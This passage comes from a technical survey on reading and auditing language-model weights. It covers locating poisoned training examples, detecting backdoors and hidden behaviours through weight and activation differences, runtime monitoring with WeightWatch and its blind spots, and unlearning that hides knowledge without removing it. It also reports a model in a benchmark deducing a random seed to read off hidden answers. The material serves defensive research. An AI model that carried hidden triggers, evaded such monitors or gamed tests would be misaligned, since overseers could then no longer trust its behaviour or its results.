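Activation gradients can also help find the training examples behind a bad output. Earlier methods compared the parameter gradients of the output and each training example, but those gradients have very many entries, and their magnitude depends heavily on the length of the response. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each example with two vectors from one layer. The first is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at the first token of the response, which shows how the stream should change to start that response. The method joins the two vectors and ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and that of the bad output.

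One test used Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 harmful ones. Of the 100 training examples that the new method ranked highest for a harmful output, 99.6% were harmful, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier method. In another test, 5% of the training examples were poisoned with a secret trigger, "TY", and a response with altered sentiment. The new method's top 100 were 99.9% poisoned, while the earlier methods did little better than the 5% expected by chance. The new method also found examples that had taught a model to call silver "Na", and could highlight "Na" within them.

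After full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model, the method took 0.43 hours, while the best earlier method took 140 hours. With LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model, both took about five hours.

The accuracy figures show that the method finds the examples Li and colleagues planted, but they don't establish that it finds the examples that caused each output. The planted examples resemble the test prompts, and in the backdoor test they share the same trigger, so the method could identify them by similarity even if some had little effect on training. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining would test causation more directly.

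### Gradients and activations as sources of features

The two vectors in that method contain different information. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared them systematically in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, using 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They learned directions for concepts such as gender, language and grammatical number from activations, activation gradients and parameter gradients. For each source, they either averaged the differences between contrasting examples or trained GRADIEND's encoder and decoder.

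Activations were best for detecting a concept, while gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour. With simple averaging, directions from activation gradients changed the probability of the target token about twice as much as directions from activations, but most of this advantage depended on choosing a suitable layer. Features from sparse autoencoders had the weakest effect on behaviour. Detection was generally worse with the trained encoder than with the simple average, and for gradients the encoder typically didn't improve control, so the average is the better starting point.

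The test of control somewhat favours gradients. It measures how much more likely *he* becomes than *she* as the next token, and the gradient is calculated to show how to increase exactly that. The activation method has to compare texts that already contain *he* or *she*, so it uses a later position than the one where the model predicts the word. Position doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though, because choosing autoencoder features from the earlier position raised their average effect only from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. The tests didn't measure how the changes affect longer passages of text.

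## Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

A gradient shows how training would change a model's weights. If both the original model and a fine-tuned copy are available, subtracting one from the other shows how training did change them:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}.$$

For any input $x$, the fine-tuned matrix's output differs from the original's by exactly $\Delta W x$. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B were available for download in July 2025. Publishers often don't release the training data. A copy could contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

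### Subtracting, ranking and splitting

1. **Prepare and subtract.** Fold each version's normalisation gains into its own weights, since fine-tuning may have changed the gains too. For an attention head, subtract the OV and QK products, not the thin matrices behind them.
2. **Rank the components.** Divide the length of each component's change by the length of its original weights.
3. **Split the difference.** Apply SVD to $\Delta W$ and read the strongest pieces through the vocabulary.
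4. **Run both models on some text** to see which of these pieces have an effect.

For example, the toy model from earlier might have an MLP output matrix with three neurons. The third coordinate of the model's stream separates *Monday* from *Friday*.

| Neuron | Output vector before | Output vector after | Length of change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(10, 0, 0)$ | $(10, 0, -0.3)$ | 0.3 | 3% |
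| 2 | $(0, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 1, -0.4)$ | 0.4 | 40% |
| 3 | $(0, 0, 2)$ | $(0.05, 0, 2)$ | 0.05 | 2.5% |

With the output vectors as columns, the difference is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.3 & -0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neuron 2 ranks far ahead of the others, but SVD shows that neurons 1 and 2 changed together. The strongest piece has a singular value of 0.5 and accounts for 99% of the squared change. It reads the pattern $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ across the neurons and writes $(0, 0, -1)$, which scores 1 for *Friday*, $-1$ for *Monday* and 0 for both drinks. When the first two neurons are active, this piece therefore raises the logit of *Friday* and lowers that of *Monday*. If their activations are 3 and 4, each logit changes by 2.5.

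Reading only the fine-tuned matrix would miss this. Its strongest write direction is $(1.00, 0.00, -0.03)$, which is almost the same as before fine-tuning and mainly separates drinks from weekdays.

### Why low-rank adapters are easier still

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights mostly cancels what the model learned before fine-tuning, because both versions contain it. The difference is often simple, but after full fine-tuning it still has as many entries as the original matrix and usually has full rank.

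A LoRA adapter limits the rank of the weight change in advance by storing it as a product $\Delta W = BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and SVD of $\Delta W$ returns at most 16 pieces. As with an attention head, it is better to decompose the product than to read the columns of $B$ separately.

The subtraction can also be between two fine-tuned copies of a model, without the original. The forum post *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes training one copy to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's. This removes anything both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples. The post uses the resulting difference to monitor how a model's weights develop during training, and LoRA worked better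 for this than full fine-tuning.

### Finding a backdoor's name in the difference

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models. Each method produced a ranked list of tokens. The best method projected the weight difference through the base model's J++ lens, and in 11 of 12 settings the first ten tokens on its list included one that named the backdoor.

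They also found that each family of methods has blind spots that the others lack. Fine-tuning designed to evade one family can still leave traces that another can detect, so it makes sense to use more than one.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* describes earlier audits that had weaker results. One detector projected the top singular vector of a single layer's update onto the vocabulary. The backdoor's output appeared among the top tokens mainly when a large share of the training examples contained the backdoor. Another detector, TRACE, needed known backdoored updates for comparison and reached an average AUROC of 0.72, which is roughly the chance that a backdoored update scores higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. A third audit looked for models that had been modified to stop refusing requests, but its weight signal responded to any low-rank edit,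 including harmless ones.

### Monitoring a model along its strongest changes

Zhong and Raghunathan use weight differences to monitor a model while people use it. Their method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest write directions from the change in each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 from the change in its MLP output matrix. On every chat, it measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. It flags the chat if any value falls outside the range of earlier values, then widens the range to include it.

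This rule limits the rate of false alarms. After $n - 1$ ordinary chats, the next one has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so 256,000 chats are enough to keep the rate at or below about 1%. The rate can be lower in practice because one unusual chat often sets several records at once.

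Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, and models that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget a topic. For the models trained to forget, a flag counts as correct if the question is about the forgotten topic.

| Fine-tuned model | Correctly flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of backdoor | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
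| LoRA, backdoor with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two kinds of backdoor | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, backdoor with several triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Trained to avoid harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

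The paper's headline range for backdoors, 93–100%, leaves out the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan think the rate there was low because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the chats that set the normal range. With other trigger words, the rate was much higher. The explanation is plausible, and it points to a general weakness of the method. Once a trigger has appeared in the traffic, its values count as normal, so an operator has to act on the first flag.

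On the five models with poisoned feedback, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

The same directions can help audit a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the chats with the most extreme values along each direction. Twenty-six of Qwen's directions involved emoji, compared with two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. Qwen also used emoji most, in 50% of replies where they would be appropriate. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in only 6%, so the number of directions is a poor measure of how common a behaviour is.

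It is also a poor guide to the training data. Political content made up 2–4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but none of the directions reflected it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1%, yet accounted for three directions. They suggest that some data doesn't change a model's behaviour, and recommend confirming each finding by testing the model.

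This kind of audit can find a backdoor only if its trigger occurs in the chats. Monitoring can catch a backdoor only if its trigger is absent from the chats used to set the normal range. Their forum post, *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, adds that the method is coarse, assumes that SVD gives the right directions and can't handle superposition. They recommend it as a lightweight tool rather than a full account of what fine-tuning did.

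### Comparing the same neuron in both models

Singular directions mix many neurons. Shone and Dunlap instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They tested models with backdoors, emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples) or traits from subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

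A neuron's contribution can change in two ways. If its activation goes from $a$ to $a'$ and its output vector from $w$ to $w'$, then

$$a' w' - a w = \underbrace{(a' - a)\,w}_{\text{used more or less}} + \underbrace{a'\,(w' - w)}_{\text{writes something new}}.$$

Suppose the activation rises from 1 to 3, and the output vector changes from $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.1, 1)$. The first term, from the change in activation, is $(0, 0, 2)$. The second, from the change in the output vector, is $(0, 0.3, 0)$. The first is much larger, so the neuron's contribution mostly grows in its original direction.

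Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired during pretraining. This helps auditors because descriptions of the base model's neurons should usually still apply to the fine-tuned model. But a neuron's activation can change even if its own weights don't, since earlier layers may send it different inputs. A full comparison therefore requires running both models as well as subtracting their weights.

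They then tested whether neuron readings help an auditor. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the details. The test used 68 LoRA adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 clean. The hidden behaviours included false beliefs, exploiting flaws in a reward, and assuming the user's gender. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without knowing how the adapter had been trained.

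| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering the model along the largest weight changes | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. With neuron readings, the auditor still identified the behaviour all three times.

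The weight changes account for more of the improvement than the neuron readings do, although the readings came last, when only the harder cases remained. The percentages cover only adapters with something to find, so they don't measure how often the auditor would report a finding in an adapter with nothing to find. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using a description of each adapter's training.

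Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons for detecting harmful text and steering a model. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that were supposed to have forgotten facts about cyberattacks. In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. But 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the highest probability to the text of the correct answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

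Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and comparing neurons before and after helped to show how. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a separate controlled study, which found that information can look forgotten on standard tests even when differently worded questions and strategic prompts still bring it out. With WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan also partly restored "forgotten" knowledge in one model by changing its activations along the directions they had found. A low test score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

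### Traces in the activations

One can subtract activations instead of weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference between their middle-layer residual streams at each of the first five tokens. It then projects the averages onto the vocabulary. A second technique, Patchscope, inserts an average into a word-repetition prompt and records which word the model produces.

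The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the results often show what it was about. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the top tokens included *cat*, *tiger* and *kitty*. Adding the same difference to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist produced the phrase "cozy cat coffee".

The tests covered 33 models based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with ADL results was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

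They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking words lowers the loss on all of them, and there are no examples on other topics where it would raise the loss. When they removed the trace, the model did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though the model sometimes learned its intended behaviour less well.

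The approaches differ in what they require:

| Approach | Models needed | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of the weight difference | Both, but neither has to run | None |
| WeightWatch | Both, but only the fine-tuned one runs | Ordinary chats |
| Comparing neurons | Both, running | Text that activates the neurons |
| ADL | Both, running | Any random text |

ADL combines the effects of all the changes up to the middle layer, so it can pick up many small changes that point in the same direction. But it works only if the new behaviour leaks into unrelated text. A weight difference contains the change even if the behaviour doesn't leak, although someone still has to recognise it.

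Another approach, described in *LoRAcles*, is to train a language model that takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Many adapters are first made from small sets of documents, and the model then learns to answer questions about the documents from the adapters alone. The resulting models did better than any earlier method on AuditBench (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*), a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. They could also detect subliminal learning. Their answers are best treated as hypotheses, since they don't show which weights support them.

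### Following components through pretraining

Components change much more during pretraining than during fine-tuning, which is much shorter. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model to trace which attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed to each token in sentences that stated 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada. They sorted the components into general ones, which contributed across whole sentences, and more specialised ones, such as those that mattered only for certain answers.

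The first snapshot had 113 active heads out of the model's 1,024, and the finished model had 423. The number of general heads rose from 94 to 233, and these heads mostly kept their role. The number of heads specific to individual answers rose from 11 to 99, with high turnover. Feed-forward layers were more stable than heads.

Hakimi and colleagues measured turnover by dividing the number of heads that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For answer-specific heads, this overlap was only 0.2 between the last snapshot and the finished model, the same as for two sets of 99 heads with 33 in common. The last snapshot came after 838 billion tokens and the finished model after about 2.7 trillion, so more than two thirds of the training took place between them. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that roles were still changing at the very end of training.

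The roles come from running the model on facts, not from reading its weights. They also depend on a threshold for what counts as contributing, so a head near the threshold can seem to switch roles after a tiny change. Still, the results suggest rechecking a specialised head's label before applying it to a distant checkpoint.

### What a weight difference can miss

A large change can be unimportant. Fine-tuning might rewrite a neuron that rarely fires, or double a weight vector that was close to zero. The opposite mistake, overlooking a small change that matters, is harder to notice. Suppose training moves the output vectors of 10,000 neurons by 0.001 each, all in one direction, and moves the output vector of one other neuron by 1 in a different direction. The spread-out change has a singular value of 0.1 and the concentrated one a singular value of 1. But if all of these neurons have an activation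 of 1, the spread-out change adds a vector of length 10 to the residual stream, while the concentrated one adds a vector of length 1.

Ranking the pieces by their average output on real text, as described for SVD, would put the spread-out change first if the text activates those neurons. But if training also spreads the change over many layers, it may not stand out in any single matrix.

Most of the detection rates above come from models trained for one narrow purpose. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as a base model turned into a chat assistant. That warning concerns activations, but a weight difference that contains one behaviour should also be easier to read than one that contains hundreds. The audits of OLMo, Qwen and Llama were more realistic, but nobody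 has a complete list of what those models learned, so there is no way to calculate what share the audits found.

Finally, the earlier version is often unavailable, or it isn't the version that the fine-tuning started from. In the second case, the difference also includes whatever training separates the two versions. Even subtracting the correct base model doesn't reveal a backdoor that the base model already contained, because the backdoor cancels out. Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

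## Testing a reading and judging what it shows about behaviour

A reading can sound convincing and still be wrong, so it needs a test that it could fail. The table lists the main tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the procedure on random or shuffled weights | The result depends on what the network learned | An untrained network scores just as well, so the score is no evidence of a learned mechanism |
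| Predict where the component matters in new text | The reading holds beyond the examples it came from | The reading is wrong, too narrow, or hard to express in the form the test requires |
| Remove the component | The model relied on it for the inputs tested | The reading is wrong, or another component took over |
| Apply the procedure to a network with a known mechanism | The procedure can find mechanisms of that kind | Its results on other networks need separate support |

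Only the last test has a known right answer, but it tests the procedure and not any particular reading of an ordinary model.

### Random weights

The random-weights check, which some gradient maps fail, also exposed a weakness in a common way of scoring sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) copied Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced every weight in the copies with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix. They trained autoencoders on the activations of both versions and used a language model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each description by giving a language model text with some tokens highlighted and having it classify whether the highlighting fitted the description.

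The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, but the random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones. In a further control, each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

One possible explanation is that a random network still responds consistently to a particular word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a description such as "active on *the*" is easy to write and true. The score measures whether a description fits, not whether training created the feature. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, but the random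 models' features stayed simple.

The choice of baseline matters too. Pythia's weights from before training gave results less like the trained model's than the random copies did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. A good baseline therefore keeps the size of the weights in each matrix and destroys only their arrangement. Shuffling the entries within each matrix does this exactly. A fair comparison repeats the whole procedure on the shuffled copy, including any step that picks the best examples. If 30% of readings pass on the real model and 25% pass on the shuffled one, most of the passes are not evidence of learning.

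### Describing single weights and checking on new text

The most detailed test of this kind, which examines single weights, comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. When they pruned such a model to the parts needed for one task, the remaining neurons often matched natural concepts. However, in their announcement they describe these models as extremely expensive to train and run, and consider it unlikely that anyone will pretrain a frontier model this way.

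Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight can have one description that holds across all the text a model trained on. For each weight, their procedure is:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on some text, and measure how much the prediction changes at each token.
2. Take the tokens that account for 90% of the total change and show them, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model.
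3. Have the language model write 100 candidate descriptions. Each one is a short Python function that returns true at the tokens where the weight should matter.
4. Score the candidates, keep the best, and score it again on new text.

The score comes from switching the weight on only in some places. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the unchanged model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight works only where description $f$ is true. Then

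$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}),$$

where the inverse is the recovery when the weight works only where $f$ is *false*. Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0010 without it. If switching the weight on where the description is true gives 2.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If switching it on everywhere else gives 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A description that picks out a random 40% of tokens would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, for a score of 0.4. To pass, a description needs a score of at least 0.75 and may be true at no more than half of all tokens.

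One weight in Gao and colleagues' Python-writing model matters at the words "import" and "from". The weight's description had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights sampled from each model's MLP layers passed.

| Model | On the original text | On one new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
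| Sparse story model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a share of 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, in line with the column for one new text. The last column is the best guide, because a single sample of text can give a weight a misleadingly high score. When the text changed, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with only 47% in Pythia-70m.

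The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text. Even there, part of the gap arises because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect on the loss, which leaves little for a description to recover. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed reliably, while the Pythia sample contained no weights with an effect that large. A low pass rate in a dense model may therefore mean that a single weight is too small a unit, as one would expect under superposition, rather than that the model's computation is unreadable.

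The pass rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing it moved the rates by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Results also depend on which tokens a description can refer to. One weight helps the code model avoid closing a quotation too early. When a description could refer only to the current token, the best score was $-0.98$, because a quotation mark looks the same at the start of a quotation as at the end. Allowing the description to refer to the previous eight tokens as well raised the score to 0.83. A weight that depends on something harder to express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, would fail even if its role were simple.

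Reading weights one by one can still reveal things that activations don't show. The activations of one neuron in the sparse story model suggest that it detects speech verbs such as "whispered". Some of its input weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its activation after "thought" and "believed", or at commas and full stops. These descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. The new texts were also the same kind as the old ones.

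### Removing the component

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tied capabilities to particular attention heads by showing that a model loses a capability when the corresponding heads are removed. Interpreting such a result requires removing random heads for comparison and testing the model's other abilities. Suppose removing five heads lowers arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 30%. This supports tying arithmetic to those heads if removing five random heads leaves accuracy at 78% and the model's other abilities hardly suffer. If removing random heads lowers accuracy to 35%, removing almost any five heads would have a similar effect.

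If removing a component does not have the expected effect, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may do the same work, as with the six neurons for "an". The next step is to remove the component along with others that have similar output vectors or roles.

One can also reverse the test by keeping only the components in an explanation and removing the rest. If the model still does the task, those components are enough to do it, but the full model may do it another way. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori reproduced the main results on weight-sparse models and found evidence that their pruned circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. Pruning searches for a small set of components that can do the task, so it may find one that the full model doesn't rely on.

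### Recovering a known mechanism

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so researchers test decompositions on small networks whose mechanism they know because they built them. In the example of the five arrows stored in two dimensions, they can check whether a decomposition recovers those five arrows.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used this approach on a toy model that computes logical functions. The transcoders rewrote multi-step calculations as sums of one-step calculations, which gave the right outputs but misrepresented the mechanism. Suppose a model first works out whether A and B differ, and then whether that result differs from C. The answer is true for four of the eight combinations of A, B and C, so four features, one for each of those four, could produce it directly. An explanation built from those features would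 predict every output correctly, so tests on new inputs alone would never detect the error. But it could not predict what happens if someone changes the intermediate result, because it doesn't include one.

Passing a test is also limited evidence, because a small, tidy mechanism may be much easier to find than a natural one, and knowledge of how researchers built the test can leak into the method. The next group of methods shows both problems.

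### Language models that read weights

Researchers can also print a network's weights as text, give them to a language model, and ask what the network does. Takehi and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play. Kundu (2026) points out in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that most of their tests had one to four attempts and no controls. A correct answer could therefore come from the weights or from a guess about which networks people usually train.

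Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tried to separate the two. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights of small image classifiers, with no tools and no way to run the classifiers. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs with four classes of vehicles and six of animals. Ahmed also reordered its outputs, which leaves the calculation unchanged, and shuffled the values within each array of weights, which destroys it.

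| Version of the classifier | Accuracy of the classifier | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Values shuffled | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

After the reordering, Claude correctly found which four outputs belonged together, but it named the classes as if they were still in the standard order. It was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. It had found a real pattern in the weights but taken the meaning from memory. When the values were shuffled, it noticed that the pattern was missing but not that the weights were scrambled. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and identified the output for trees as *frog*.

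These are mostly single runs. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Network size clearly matters, since Liu and Yang found in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 a Python environment for some tests but did not let it run the networks. Given three small language models without their embeddings, it had to find the induction heads and name the language of the training text. Its list included the strongest induction head in all 15 attempts, and every head it listed had a higher measured score than every head it left out. But it answered "English" every time and was right in only five attempts. The OV and QK matrices determine much of what a head does, but without the embeddings, little in the weights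 shows which character is which.

Kundu's controls also revealed a mistake in the design. To hide which task each of four control networks had learned, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs until all four had the same shape. That shape happened to be the standard one for one of the tasks, a moon-landing game, and Claude named that game in 26 of 28 attempts. But Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so its answers were not entirely guesswork.

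In the largest test, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026, *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*) gave GPT-6 Astra a Python environment and up to 50 runs of each network. The tasks included reading, repairing and merging small networks.

| What determines the right answer | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical assumption | 256 of 271 |
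| Behaviour on real data that Astra doesn't see | 514 of 742 |

The rows also differ in other ways, since many networks in the first row were written by a program instead of trained. Among trained networks alone, the failure rate was 6% when the answer did not depend on unseen data and 31% when it did.

Answers also leaked in early versions of some of the test's tasks. Astra worked out the random seed used to generate a network's starting weights, regenerated them, and used them to read off the hidden answer. After Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani rebuilt one of these tasks, passes fell from four out of five to none.

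### When weights are enough to predict behaviour

Some of those successes are full predictions of behaviour. In one task, a network with six internal counters produced outputs that could take more than $10^{13}$ steps to repeat. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and calculated when the outputs would repeat, without running the network. The same calculation is easy to do by hand with two counters. If an output switches on when a counter of period 3 is at 2 and a counter of period 5 is at 3, it switches on at step 8 and every 15 steps after that.

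In another task, Astra noticed that the inputs to a layer could never be negative and that about 110 of its 128 ReLU neurons had no negative weights or biases. These neurons' weighted sums could therefore never be negative. This proved that the neurons were linear for every possible photograph, which testing a sample of photographs could not have done.

Such proofs need a small network and a precise description of its inputs. For a language model, researchers usually don't know which inputs will arrive or what the rest of the network will do with them. A correct reading then shows that a mechanism exists, but leaves three questions about behaviour open.

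**How often does the model use the mechanism?** The large weight from "IN" to "utions" exists but is never useful to the model. The merging tasks are a harder case. Half of the retrained neurons in each network did nothing on photographs, but the designers had trained them to respond strongly to artificial images. Astra chose which neurons to keep by testing them on images it had made itself, so the idle neurons looked important. As the designers strengthened this training, Astra's passes fell from 9 of 9 to 2 of 10.

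The obvious solution is to measure how much a mechanism is used on realistic inputs. If there are none, the model file sometimes contains other clues. In nearly all of the misleading cases, a short program found the answer from the weights alone by keeping the neurons that retraining had changed the most. In a separate task, Astra used the variances stored in a normalisation layer to work out how the colours of neighbouring pixels were related in the training photographs. The normalisation layers of current language models don't store such statistics, so this method won't work on them. Whether frequency of use matters also depends on the purpose of the analysis. For an auditor looking for a backdoor, a mechanism that almost never runs may be the most important one in the model.

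**Do other paths outweigh it?** They did for the newline feature described earlier. Its largest weights came from text positions, but attention almost exactly offset them. On any given input, one can check for this by listing every direct contribution to a neuron or a logit and comparing their sizes and signs. This requires running the model and covers only the inputs one tries. Effects that pass through later nonlinear steps don't simply add, so they need a removal test.

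**Does another mechanism do the same job?** Takehi and colleagues had Astra improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in two MLP layers and removed it, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Kundu gave Claude the same problem. Claude rescaled the final normalisation and changed the scores the model assigns to "Wait" and to the marker that ends its reasoning, leaving those two layers unchanged. The test score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. Rescaling the normalisation alone, which makes the model's choice of words more random, raised it to about 21%.

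Astra's direction may well have contributed to the repetition, but a successful edit could not show that it was the only cause, or even the best place to intervene. Researchers can at most search for components that could take its place, by removing related components together or by training the edited model briefly to see whether the behaviour returns. Showing that no other mechanism exists would require a nearly complete account of the model, which no current method provides.

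### The choice of text

The replies to all three questions rely on running the model on some inputs, so an objection by testingthewaters applies to each. If researchers mostly use ordinary web text, they may find components easy to interpret because ordinary text is easy. testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should have to predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt. Besides the gibberish and jailbreaks mentioned earlier, testingthewaters proposes tests on tokens known to cause strange behaviour and on documents that developers emphasise in training, such as system prompts.

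The objection is strong against any single percentage of "interpretable" components. In Pythia-70m, many weights' scores changed when they were measured on a different sample of the *same kind* of text. The objection is weaker against an individual reading, because anyone can check the reading's predictions on unfamiliar text. If a weight is said to matter at "import" and "from" in code, a researcher can test it on gibberish that contains those words. The weights also stay the same from one text to another, so if the description fails on the new text, the researcher can correct it and still use the old evidence for the kind of text it came from. It would help if studies reported separate results for ordinary text, adversarial prompts and nonsense.

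### Finding a fact and changing it

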